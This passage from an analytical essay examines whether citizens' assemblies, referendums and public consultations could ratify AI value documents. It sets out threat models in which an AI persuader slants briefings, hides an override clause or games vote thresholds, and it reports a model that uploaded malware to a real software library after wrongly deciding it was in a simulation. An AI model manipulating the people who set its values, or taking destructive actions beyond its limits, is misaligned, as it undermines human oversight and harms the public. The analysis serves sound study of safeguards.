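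Many of the changes in Dallas didn't last. Stanford CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement* describes the narrowing of party differences as short-term, and a teaching page, PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022), includes a question for students about why people "ultimately went back to their old views". But *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, by Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, reports that about a year later, participants and the comparison group still differed in how they intended to vote.

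The effect of AI persuasion also faded within months in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. So we can't tell from an opinion's fading whether manipulation or careful thought produced it.

### Polarization in 372 small groups

Luskin, Sood, Fishkin and Hahn looked for group polarization in 21 deliberative polls, most of them in the United States and Britain. The 5,736 participants discussed 139 issues in 372 small groups, which gave the researchers 2,601 group-issue pairs.

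The researchers put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured polarization along with two other possible effects of discussion. *Homogenization* was how much the group's spread of opinion shrank. *Domination* was how far the group's average opinion moved towards the initial opinions of its men, or of its better-educated or richer members.

Groups polarized in only 45% of cases, and on average moved towards the middle by 0.022. Opinions became more alike in about 60% of cases, but the average change in their spread was tiny. Domination occurred slightly less than half the time on every measure. Participants did change their minds, and the average opinion across a poll shifted by 0.092 on a typical issue.

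These groups did much better than the Colorado groups, and the sample is far larger. They probably did better because they were mixed, had moderators and balanced materials, and never voted, even by a show of hands. But Fishkin invented the method, so a similar study by researchers with no stake in it would be useful.

These measures also wouldn't detect a slanted briefing. Suppose one group starts at 0.6 and another at 0.4, and a slanted briefing moves both up by 0.1. The first group has polarized by 0.1 and the second has moderated by 0.1, so average polarization is zero even though both groups moved towards approval. The study is good evidence that a well-run discussion needn't exaggerate a group's initial leaning, but it provides very little evidence about whether somebody outside the group is steering it.

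Ratification also needs a verdict, which deliberative polls are designed not to produce. Organisers could produce one by counting confidential answers against a threshold fixed in advance, but members would know they were voting. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, a meta-analysis, associates voting, strategic involvement by interested parties and a large influence on policy with weaker, unchanged or even negative effects on participants' reasoning. An assembly that ratified an AI's values would probably have all three features. The association may not be causal, since the most contentious subjects also attract lobbyists and require a vote.

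### Does the discussion do the work?

America in One Room couldn't separate the effects of discussion and briefing, because the comparison group had neither. An Australian citizens' jury, a smaller version of an assembly, offers some evidence about their separate effects. In January 2000, twelve people from Far North Queensland spent four days considering the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through protected rainforest. They visited the site on the first day, heard witnesses for two days, and spent the last day discussing the evidence and writing a report.

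*Deliberation in the Wilderness* (Niemeyer and Blamey, 2005) reports how the twelve jurors ranked five options, from surfacing the road to closing it. At the start, seven put closure last and only two put it first. By the end, seven put it first and nobody put it last.

In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) found that most of the change in opinions came before the day set aside for discussion. They concluded that private reflection might matter much more than supporters of deliberation usually assume. The information phase came first and lasted three times as long as the discussion, but they argued that this didn't explain the result, because opinions hadn't changed steadily over time or always in the same direction.

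In *The Importance of Context and the Effect of Information and Deliberation*, Thompson, Escobar and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern among the 47 members of three Scottish juries on wind farms. The jurors heard one neutral witness, two in favour and two against, went home for two or three weeks, and returned for a day of discussion. The table gives their average support for wind power on a scale from −12 to 12.

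| Jury | At the start | After the witnesses | After the break | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coldstream (no wind farm nearby) | 2.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Helensburgh (wind farm proposed) | 0.4 | −6.6 | −6.4 | −8.2 |
| Aberfeldy (wind farm operating) | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| All jurors | 2.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.3 |

Nearly four-fifths of the overall shift in jurors' views happened on the day the witnesses spoke. Averages can hide the effect of discussion, though, because changes of mind in opposite directions cancel out.

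The groups in Helensburgh and Aberfeldy heard the same witnesses, but support fell by 7.0 points in one and 1.1 in the other. Although the groups were small, the difference suggests that organisers can't learn how a briefing will affect one assembly by testing it on another.

The information phase of a jury involves more than reading a leaflet at home, because it also includes questions, informal talk and the knowledge that you will soon have to defend your opinion to the others. Thompson and colleagues also describe a 2011 Irish experiment in which people who received only the information packs changed their opinions less than those who then discussed them. In *Talking it out with others vs. deliberation within*, Landemore and Mercier defend discussion using Mercier and Sperber's theory, according to which people who reason alone mostly find support for what they already think.

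### If the persuader writes the briefing

If most opinions change during the information phase, a persuader who controls that phase may succeed before the small groups meet. Suppose an AI system drafts a briefing on its own values. The briefing gives fair arguments for and against the clauses on honesty, privacy and obedience to the law, but it leaves the override clause on page nineteen off the list of issues to discuss. The experts answer questions on the listed issues, and the moderators make sure that everybody has a say on them. Each later stage works as intended, but the assembly never debates the override clause.

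Ordinary voters would be particularly vulnerable to persuasion. As Marina Lindell notes in a review of research on assemblies, studies suggest that people who know less about a subject change their opinions more. Few assembly members would arrive knowing much about how to write an AI's values.

Opponents of the draft could write their own part of the briefing, so that nobody else decides what their best arguments are. Members could also call their own witnesses. In Queensland, two of the organisers looked up answers to the jurors' questions, which helps with missing facts as long as the organisers are honest.

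A stronger precaution would be to run several assemblies at once, with briefings written by separate teams. If the verdicts consistently differed according to who wrote the briefing, the outcome would depend on the briefing. With only one assembly for each briefing, a difference could be due to chance.

France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met from October 2019 to June 2020, illustrates the dispute over organisers' influence. Its 150 members, chosen by lottery, had to propose ways to cut emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice, so they could decide how to make the cut but not whether to make it. A governance committee oversaw the programme, experts helped members develop their ideas, and lawyers helped turn those ideas into legal text.

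Critics said the organisers and speakers favoured ambitious climate policy, and that a carbon tax and nuclear power received too little attention. Members also voted on the proposals in bundles. They approved 149 and rejected only one, a 28-hour working week.

Defenders replied that the government had set the target, and that members had their own reasons for avoiding a carbon tax so soon after the yellow-vest protests, which a fuel tax had triggered. Louis-Gaëtan Giraudet and colleagues, who observed the sessions, concluded that the organisers had contributed significantly but that members had remained free to choose.

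That is a fair answer to the charge that organisers dictated the result. It is a less convincing answer to the charge that they steered it, because people can feel and appear free while choosing from a list someone else has narrowed. France would have needed a second convention with different speakers to find out how much the choice of speakers mattered.

### Undoing earlier manipulation

Niemeyer drew a more hopeful conclusion from the Queensland jury. He argues that both sides had campaigned for years with powerful symbols. Environmental groups warned that mud from the road would ruin the coral reef, while the road's supporters spoke of an isolated community's right to reach the outside world. In *Deliberation in the wilderness* (2004), he claims that these symbols had divided people who shared an underlying concern for the environment, and that the jury process reduced the symbols' influence.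 Niemeyer's *The Emancipatory Effect of Deliberation* (2011) adds a second case and claims that deliberation corrected distortions caused either by deliberate manipulation or by too much attention to symbolic issues.

The jury's report gives his account some support. All twelve jurors were concerned about the lack of scientific evidence on the road's effects. Five wanted to keep it open under strict management, partly because nobody had made a strong case that it was damaging the environment. They said they would favour closure if evidence of harm appeared. People who were only repeating a slogan about the reef would be unlikely to make their view depend on evidence in this way.

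Niemeyer's argument and the worry about briefings are compatible. The manipulation he describes happened before the jury met, and the organizers wanted to study deliberation, not to close a road. An assembly like this could help people who had spent months hearing an AI system's case for its draft, but it would help much less if the same system had also arranged the witnesses.

Organisers can bias a jury by accident. On the first day, the Queensland jurors' bus was running late and turned back about 10 kilometres before the villages at the end of the road. The jurors got out on the road's steepest section, surrounded by rainforest. One said afterwards that the visit had made him think local access wasn't a good enough reason to compromise the area. Jurors later heard from a local councillor and a witness on the Indigenous community, but Niemeyer and Blamey thought the stop had helped shape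 how some of them approached the issue.

### Asking the public as well

A referendum can reject a bad draft that an assembly approved. If the assembly passes 20% of bad drafts and the public approves 40% of those, 8% of all bad drafts pass both.

That 40% could be much higher if voters trust the assembly. They would be like the judge in Caillaud and Tirole's example, who approved without reading the report because the nurse had approved. Fred Cutler and colleagues found signs of this in British Columbia, where people who knew that ordinary citizens had written the proposal were more likely to vote for it. Trusting the assembly is sensible for a busy voter, but if a persuader has captured the assembly, that trust extends the persuader's influence to the referendum.

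British Columbia, Ireland and Chile have each held more than one referendum on the work of an assembly, a convention or a similar body. The table shows five of these votes.

| Vote | Who made the proposal | Needed to pass | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, 2005 | 160 citizens, mostly chosen by lottery | 60%, plus a majority in 60% of districts | 57.7% |
| British Columbia, 2009 | The same assembly | The same | 39.1% |
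| Ireland, 2018 | Parliament, after an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair | Simple majority | 66.4% |
| Chile, 2022 | 155 elected members | Simple majority | 38.1% |
| Chile, 2023 | 50 elected members, working from an expert draft | Simple majority | 44.2% |

British Columbia's assembly spent most of 2004 studying electoral systems. It voted 146 to 7 for the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates in districts that elect several members. In the 2005 referendum, the proposal won a majority of the overall vote and majorities in 77 of the 79 districts, but it failed because its share of the overall vote fell just short of the required 60%. The public therefore agreed with the assembly, but by a smaller margin.

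Four years later, in 2009, support was almost 19 points lower, although the proposed system was the same. The government had funded official campaigns for and against, and had changed the question so that it named the existing system as an alternative. Voters could also see maps of the new districts. The province's 2001 election, in which one party won 77 of 79 seats with about 58% of the vote, was further in the past. Voters might have understood the proposal better in 2009, or the campaign against it might have been more persuasive, and the vote totals fit both explanations.

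Lack of information probably mattered too, since many people in 2005 knew little about the assembly or the new system. Some will have voted yes because they trusted the assembly, and others will have voted no because they didn't understand the proposal, so ignorance could have pushed the result either way.

In Ireland, the assembly and referendum results were close. In 2017, 64% of the assembly's voting members supported legal abortion without restriction as to reasons. The following year, 66.4% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban so that parliament could legislate. There were worries about foreign influence on the campaign, and in its last weeks Facebook blocked foreign advertisements about the referendum and Google blocked all advertisements about it.

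The Irish result is good evidence that an assembly can reach a conclusion the public will accept on a divisive moral question. Because voters agreed with the assembly, the result doesn't show that they would reject a bad draft. They may also have reached their view independently of the assembly, since polls had found support for liberalising the law before the campaign began.

Chile had the widest gap. Its convention approved each article of a new constitution by a two-thirds vote, but 61.9% of voters rejected the complete draft. Chileans had elected the convention rather than choosing it by lottery, and little more than 40% of them voted in that election. Voting in the referendum was compulsory and about 86% took part, so the people who judged the draft were a rather different group from those who chose the drafters. In that respect, the referendum seems to have worked as a check on an unrepresentative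 body.

False claims also spread during the campaign, including that the state would be able to take people's homes. Few voters can have read all 388 articles of the draft. But rejection had led in the polls since about April 2022, three months before the final text appeared, so false claims about that text can't fully explain the result. Voters also rejected a second draft in 2023, after right-wing parties had won control of the body that wrote it. This could mean that voters dislike partisan constitutions, or that they vote no when they are unsure. The check also had a downside, because the country kept the old constitution that 78% of voters had chosen to replace in 2020.

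A deliberative poll held just before a referendum can help separate these explanations. Australia tried this in 1999, before voters decided whether to become a republic with a president appointed by parliament. After a weekend of briefing and discussion, about 73% of the poll's participants supported the change. Two weeks later, only 45% of voters did. If the briefing was fair, the gap suggests that many voters would have chosen differently with more information. The same gap would appear if the weekend had been slanted, so the method needs a briefing that both sides accept.

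Somebody may also rewrite the assembly's draft before the referendum. An Irish assembly asked for a commitment to support care, but the government wrote a weaker amendment on care within families, which 74% of voters rejected in March 2024. A referendum on an AI's values would check the assembly's draft only if voters saw the text the assembly had approved.

### Waiting and voting again

A second vote some months later could block a draft that passed only because of a burst of persuasion. Suppose 46% of voters would approve a draft without a persuader, and an intense campaign raises this to 54%. If the campaign's effect fades as much as it did in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, about 15% of it will remain, so support at the second vote will be about 47% and the draft will fail.

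Waiting for persuasion to fade is a fragile protection, because the persuader can campaign again. An assembly's organisers might keep the persuader away from 100 people for six months, but nobody could keep it away from a whole electorate. A delay is more useful for giving people time to gather evidence. Outside researchers can test the draft, journalists can question the people who wrote it, and someone may read a section that everyone had overlooked.

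The rules for a second vote matter a lot. Suppose each vote passes 30% of bad drafts and 90% of good ones, independently of the other.

| Rule | Bad drafts approved | Good drafts approved |
|---|---|---|
| One vote | 30% | 90% |
| Must pass both of two votes | 9% | 81% |
| Must pass either of two votes | 51% | 99% |

Requiring two approvals makes wrongful approval much rarer, while allowing a second attempt after a defeat makes it more common. The two results won't be fully independent in practice, and the second vote adds no protection against an argument that would fool the voters both times.

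Nevada already requires voters to approve a citizen-proposed amendment to the state constitution at two general elections in a row. In 2022, 53% of voters supported an amendment for open primaries and ranked-choice voting, but in 2024 only 47% did, and it failed. As in British Columbia, voters might have reconsidered or a campaign might have talked them out of it, but under Nevada's rule, winning one vote isn't enough to change the constitution.

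The delay also has drawbacks. In the example, the share of good drafts that fail rises from 10% to 19%, and competitors gain time to launch first. AI companies release new models every few months, so voters might approve values for a system its developer has already replaced. A rich persuader can also pay for two campaigns more easily than a group of volunteers can.

One compromise is to approve the values for a year and let them lapse unless the public votes to renew them. Voters could then judge the system by its behavior as well as its draft values. The developer would have to be able to withdraw the system, which may be impossible with a very capable successor. Many voters might also have spent a year taking the system's advice before the renewal vote.

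## What have public processes for writing AI values done so far?

AI developers have consulted the public about their systems' values, but they have mostly asked for input. People suggest principles, vote on them or rate examples, and the developer decides what goes into the document. Ratification needs a finished draft that people can reject, as Chilean voters could reject their new constitution even though a convention had approved every article. People who can only give input cannot stop a bad draft that a persuader has already got past the developer.

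### Collective Constitutional AI, step by step

The best-documented example dates from 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already using Constitutional AI, a method in which a model learns to prefer responses that fit a written list of principles. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges that a small number of developers set a model's values, with little opportunity for public input. The company wanted to know whether it could train a model on principles from the public instead.

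Its partner was the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. According to Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*, the organisation had created "alignment assemblies" earlier that year to explore how the public could shape AI. The name is a little misleading here, because the participants never met. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the steps:

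| Step | What happened | Who could have changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | A survey company found 1,002 US adults, balanced by age, gender, income and region | The survey company, and the researchers, who screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI |
| Examples | The researchers supplied 21 seed statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's own constitution | The researchers |
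| Proposals and votes | Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes | The participants |
| Moderation | The researchers cut the list to 275 statements | The researchers |
| Selection | The statements with the most agreement across opinion groups went through, up to a total of 95 ideas | The participants, and the researchers, who chose the formula and the cutoff |
| Rewriting | The researchers merged similar statements and turned them into instructions for a model | The researchers |
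| Training and testing | Anthropic trained a model on the result and compared it with one trained on its own constitution | Anthropic |

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) records the request to participants as "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants voted on Polis, an open-source platform where people agree with, disagree with or pass on each other's short statements. Each person had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They cast about 38 votes each, so a typical participant voted on no more than about a seventh of the 275 statements that were kept.

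Moderation required judgement. The researchers removed hateful, badly worded and duplicate statements, as well as ones they considered irrelevant. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. But whether an AI should report its users is a question about values, and it becomes a practical one once a system can send emails.

### How a statement got into the constitution

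The selection rule was meant to stop a majority from imposing its views. Software sorted the participants into opinion groups according to how they had voted, and found two. Each statement then received a score for "group-aware consensus", which with two groups is

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B),

where each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees.

If everyone in group A and 60% of an equally large group B agree with a statement, it has 80% support overall but scores only 0.60. A statement that 85% of each group supports scores about 0.72. In 2023 the cutoff turned out to be 0.723, so a statement needed roughly 85% support in both groups.

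That figure depended on the length of Anthropic's constitution, not on how much agreement the researchers thought was enough. They counted 95 separate ideas in the constitution and accepted the highest-scoring public statements until they also had 95, partly because they thought training was more likely to work with a document of similar length. If Anthropic's constitution had been twice as long, the public's version would have included less popular statements.

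Two or three people did the merging and counting independently, then settled their disagreements. They changed the wording as little as they could. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They also published the anonymised votes and the code, so outsiders can recalculate the scores. This helps guard against a dishonest organiser, and most later consultations would be better if they did the same.

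### What the public's version changed

About half the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often described what the AI should do than what it should avoid.

Anthropic trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models scored almost the same on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public version and 72.4% for Anthropic's) and school maths (85.6% and 85.2%). People who chatted with both models found them about equally helpful but slightly preferred Anthropic's version on harmlessness, by 22 rating points, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability, age and religion.

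In a test of political opinions, the public model's answers surprisingly matched Americans' opinions slightly less well than the other model's did, by two or three percentage points for every political group from very liberal to very conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model declined to give an opinion more often, probably because of the principles about being unbiased. But it was more willing to answer questions about factual controversies. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

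Someone who votes for "unbiased" may not expect a chatbot that avoids political questions. She would have to see the model to know whether she wanted to change her vote. Huang and colleagues suggest showing future participants examples of how a model behaves.

### Could the participants say no?

Participants could vote against individual statements, and enough votes against a statement could keep it out. But Huang and colleagues describe no vote on the finished constitution or the trained model, so participants apparently had no veto over either.

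The votes on separate statements can't replace a vote on the whole document. A participant who agrees with 90% of the 95 ideas still opposes or is unsure about nine or ten of them. She might accept those for the sake of the rest, or she might object to one so strongly that she rejects the whole document.

Statements can also conflict. Under one seed statement, the AI should protect free speech even when it encounters offensive content. Under another, it should not say racist or sexist things. Someone could easily agree with both, but a user's request for help with a racist joke would bring them into conflict. The researchers included each principle independently and left the model to resolve such conflicts, and they acknowledge that these trade-offs need much more human input.

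The lack of a final vote would also help a persuader. A drafter could wait until voting on the statements closed and then add something unpopular, such as an override clause, without giving participants a chance to object. Nothing suggests that anyone did this in 2023, and the published data would have made it easier to catch.

A vote on the finished text alone would have the opposite weakness, because people could reject the draft but couldn't propose principles for it. A combined procedure would let the public propose principles at the start and reject the result at the end.

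The practical effect on Anthropic's products was small. The company's model card for Claude 3, published in March 2024, mentions one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. The rest of the public constitution was used only in a research model.

### OpenAI asks the public

OpenAI tried similar things at the same time. In May 2023 it offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic ways to set rules for AI, and said it didn't intend the results to be binding. The following month it ran a pilot with the Collective Intelligence Project. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes the pilot, an online survey to find out which AI risks most concerned Americans. The ranking of risks was meant to inform safety tests and decisions about releasing models, so it gave the company priorities but no text to accept or reject.

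Later work concerned the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) introduced a new version in February and mentioned pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes in detail a larger effort, whose results the company published in August.

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, a third of them in the United States, and all of them could read English. Each saw between five and 20 requests that a user might make of a chatbot, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. They did this without reading the Model Spec. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time. The biggest disagreements were about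 political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures how often people's choices matched one AI model's interpretation of the document, not how many people approved of it. OpenAI probably compared the responses in pairs, in which case two random rankings would agree half the time. The figure also depends on which requests were used as examples. A participant could agree with the document on every request she saw without being shown one that would have revealed a problem with it.

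The company tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model wrote the proposals and checked whether they would bring the AI's rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher wrote them, and an AI model judged whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, including that people wanted a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent.

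OpenAI's internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less likely to accept changes to the rules that rank highest in the document. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidelines on political content. OpenAI says it didn't check the final proposals with participants, so it may have misread what they wanted.

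The survey's design gave decent reasons for not making its results binding. Participants judged each example in isolation, so someone might have favoured allowing erotica without thinking about children's safety. They hadn't discussed the examples or weighed one principle against another. Giving these 1,000 people a veto wouldn't have been much of a safeguard, because they had never read the document.

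But this arrangement only protects against persuasion of the participants, whose rules the company can refuse. If a persuader talks the company into a bad rule, the participants can't refuse it. OpenAI presents collective alignment as a way to help keep humanity in control of AI, which seems too strong for a survey whose results the company can reject.

### How Anthropic wrote its 2026 constitution

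In January 2026 Anthropic replaced its list of principles with a long document that explains the reasons behind Claude's values. Anthropic doesn't seem to have used a public vote to write it. In an interview for W Magazine, *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Valentine (2026) describes the philosopher Amanda Askell as the document's primary author. Anthropic said it sought feedback from outside experts and input from earlier versions of Claude while writing it.

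The Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026) reports that there were more than a dozen external reviewers, including a California judge, a Vatican official and the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain. Zittrain pointed out that Anthropic doesn't claim its constitution is one in the legal sense, with authority that comes from the people it governs.

These experts could only advise, whereas the members of the public who took part in 2023 could vote. But the experts could read a complete document and object to specific clauses, while the 2023 participants apparently never saw a complete document.

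*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors. The two lead authors are human, and there is no sign that the models tried to steer the text, but an AI system has now helped write the values for its successors. Checking the models' influence would require knowing which passages they suggested and who accepted them.

Claude also uses the constitution to write training material and to rank responses for future models. Approving the text therefore isn't the same as approving the model, and a public that approved only the text would have no say over a model that didn't follow it. Anthropic admits that Claude's behaviour may not match the document. The Harvard Gazette gives the example of Mythos 5, then the company's most advanced model, which wrongly concluded that it was working on a simulated internet and uploaded malware to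 a real software library, arguably breaking one of the constitution's absolute rules.

### Consulting people and persuading them

Anthropic has since consulted more widely. Its *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes meetings with scholars, clergy and philosophers from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. Anthropic hoped these meetings might inform the constitution. The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior* reports on a two-day summit in March with about 15 Christian leaders.

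At least one experiment came out of these meetings. Some scholars had talked about how a mentor can act as an outside conscience, so Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used it just before an important action, and Anthropic reports markedly less bad behaviour on several internal tests. The company doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing to use the tool.

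The meetings also raised the possibility that a developer might persuade the people it consults. The Indian Express article *Why Anthropic is turning to religion to shape Claude's values* cites a New York Times report that Anthropic wanted both to draw on the participants' traditions and to convince them to take seriously the idea that AI systems might be conscious. Two participants gave the newspaper rather different accounts.

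Charles Camosy, a professor of medical humanities, denied that anyone had tried to manipulate the group, and he concluded that current models have no significant moral status. Mois Navon, a rabbi who teaches AI ethics, had sent Anthropic a 35-page critique of the constitution. He got the impression that Anthropic's staff thought Claude was very probably conscious, and he told them that if it was, they were "nice slave owners" and should be trying to free it.

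Neither man seems to have simply accepted what the company told him. But Keating's experiment gives reason to doubt people's memories of their earlier views, so two recollections can't settle whether the meetings changed minds. Confidential questionnaires before and after the meetings, with a comparison group, would be much better evidence. They would be especially useful if the same people later had to approve a constitution.

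### Who took part and who decided

The main processes differ a lot in whom they asked, but the developer or its research partners had the last word in all of them:

| Process | Participants | Discussion among participants | Final decision | Known effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | None described | The research team | A research model, and one principle in a later Claude constitution |
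| OpenAI's collective alignment, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | None described | OpenAI's internal review | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Anthropic's consultations, 2026 | More than a dozen reviewers, and people from over 15 religious and cross-cultural groups | Yes, at the meetings | Anthropic | At least one experiment, with the reminder tool |

Some forums have included more discussion. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Meta learned what informed people thought, but the participants were not asked to approve a document. The Collective Intelligence Project's later Global Dialogues have likewise gathered opinions on AI from people in dozens of countries.

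In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. Her proposal concerns how fast AI should develop, but independence would matter at least as much for an assembly on AI values, because a developer that chooses who takes part, which examples they see and which questions they answer can influence the result without speaking to the participants.

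### Would a persuader have succeeded?

Neither Huang and colleagues nor OpenAI reports testing whether a persuader could change the result, and Anthropic's descriptions of its 2026 consultations don't mention such a test. OpenAI's reviewers had a different concern about manipulation: that a permissive rule might let people use its models to manipulate the public.

Huang and colleagues also considered whether their own seed statements had swayed participants. They thought this unlikely because only the first few voters were much more likely to see the seeds than other statements. The argument is reasonable, but giving different seeds to two random halves of the sample would have been a proper test.

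A simple calculation can suggest how the 2023 selection rule might handle persuasion. Suppose a persuader talks to every participant about a bad principle and wins over 48% of those who don't already agree, the same share of opponents that AI won over in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. For simplicity, suppose also that 0.723 is a fixed cutoff and that support is the same in both groups.

| Support before | Support after | Score after | Passes a simple majority? | Passes the cross-group rule? |
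|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 69% | 0.47 | Yes | No |
| 70% | 84% | 0.71 | Yes | No, narrowly |
| 75% | 87% | 0.76 | Yes | Yes |

The cross-group rule would therefore keep out an unpopular principle that a simple majority would let in. It is less useful against a principle that already sounds attractive, which is presumably the kind a capable persuader would write.

Keeping a good principle out takes much less effort. A principle with 90% support in both groups scores 0.81. If the persuader changes the minds of one in ten people in one group, support there falls to 80%, the score falls to 0.72, and the principle misses the cutoff. Adding fake participants might lower the score as much without changing anyone's mind.

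A real test could use much the same procedure as in 2023. Researchers would add a few principles that people reject when they understand them, and have a random half of the participants talk to an AI persuader before voting. They would then build a separate constitution from each half's votes and check whether either contained the bad principles. Finally, they would show people the finished documents and let them refuse, to see whether people would reject bad principles that had passed the earlier votes.

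## Can coordinated or fake participants steer the result?

A persuader who can't win over enough real participants may try to bring in its own. *Coordinated influence* is planned action by many accounts or participants, real or fake, that are falsely presented as independent. It can change a verdict without a good argument, either by adding votes that shouldn't count or by making real participants think a view is more common than it is.

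If 460 of 1,000 people voting online approve an AI's draft values, the draft falls short of a majority, but adding 81 fake approvals would be enough to pass it. Critics can rebut bad arguments for the draft, but that doesn't correct for fake votes, which somebody has to find and remove.

A false impression of support is harder to measure. Approval from 81 strangers who had each read the draft would be some evidence in its favour, but approval from 81 accounts run by one company counts for no more than the company's own opinion.

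Organised participation becomes deceptive when the organiser invents people, uses real people's names without permission or hides that the messages have a common source. A charity that asks its members to write to a regulator is campaigning in the ordinary way, as long as the members know what they are sending.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

The best-documented case is from 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) asked for comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging them for faster delivery. It received more than 22 million comments. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that the state's investigators found nearly 18 million of them fake.

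An industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, at about 50 cents each. It paid marketing firms to recruit supporters, but the firms copied names and addresses they already had. One firm used information from a data breach. Law&Crime describes a comment submitted in the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud.

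There were also fake comments in favour of net neutrality. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million of them, and investigators couldn't trace another 1.6 million.

The FCC repealed the rules, but the fake comments probably didn't decide the matter, since by these figures slightly more of them supported the rules than opposed them. Still, the campaign for repeal may not have needed to change anyone's mind, because according to internal documents it aimed to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. An AI company that had already decided to launch a system could similarly use a faked consultation to make its decision look popular.

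In *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, the legal scholar Michael Herz argues that people overreacted to the scandal. A regulator is supposed to decide on the law and the evidence, so a comment matters for its content, and a million copies add nothing. The FCC gave a similar answer when critics asked it to delay the repeal. Herz accepts that millions of false votes would be outrageous, because the right result of an election depends entirely on the count.

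Some evidence supports him. *Lost in the Flood?* (2019) examined more than 1,000 mass comment campaigns aimed at the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency acknowledged the campaigns to a limited degree, but they had no comparable effect on the content of its rules. Groups' members and supporters sent identical or nearly identical messages in these campaigns, so the findings are evidence about volume more than fraud. Steven Balla, who studied the agency's handling of such comments, told Federal News Network that campaigns might also work indirectly, by drawing the attention of journalists and members of Congress who then pressure the agency.

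Herz's argument is reassuring about open requests for comments on an AI's values if the people reading the comments ignore how many there are. That reassurance doesn't extend to ratification, which is decided by counting votes.

### Did the newer campaigns change any decisions?

According to Schneier on Security (2021), investigators detected the net neutrality scheme because it was relatively crude, and AI would let people produce genuine-looking comments in bulk. Several recent campaigns have used companies that advertise AI tools, but it is hard to establish what the tools did.

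In June 2025 the board of Southern California's air quality agency voted 7–5 against rules that would have encouraged people to replace gas heaters with electric ones. It had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" platform for political campaigns. In the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), CiviClick's chief executive denies that AI wrote the emails.

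Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that the agency contacted 172 of the supposed senders and only five replied. Two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about theirs. These replies are good evidence that somebody sent at least a few messages without permission, but they don't show how many. Even if the five were a random sample of all the supposed senders, the share of unauthorised messages could be from about 15% to 95%.

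The effect on the vote is even less certain. Agency insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board, which usually receives only a handful of comments on a subject. The consultant behind the campaign said in a sponsored article that the platform had "made the ultimate difference". *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, an earlier version of the newspaper's story in Government Technology, mentions other possible causes. A federal prosecutor had threatened to sue, and about 250 people joined the board's meeting, many of them worried about cost. Even a small influence from the emails could have mattered, because the vote would have tied if one member of the majority had switched sides, but nobody can show that it did.

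A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where officials were considering a rule to phase out gas water heaters. Green (2026), in *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI*, reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the letters asking for more economic analysis. The Bay Area Council, a business group, had paid the company but didn't say what it had used Chevron's donation for. Staff then recommended a one-year delay. The letters may have contributed to that recommendation, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

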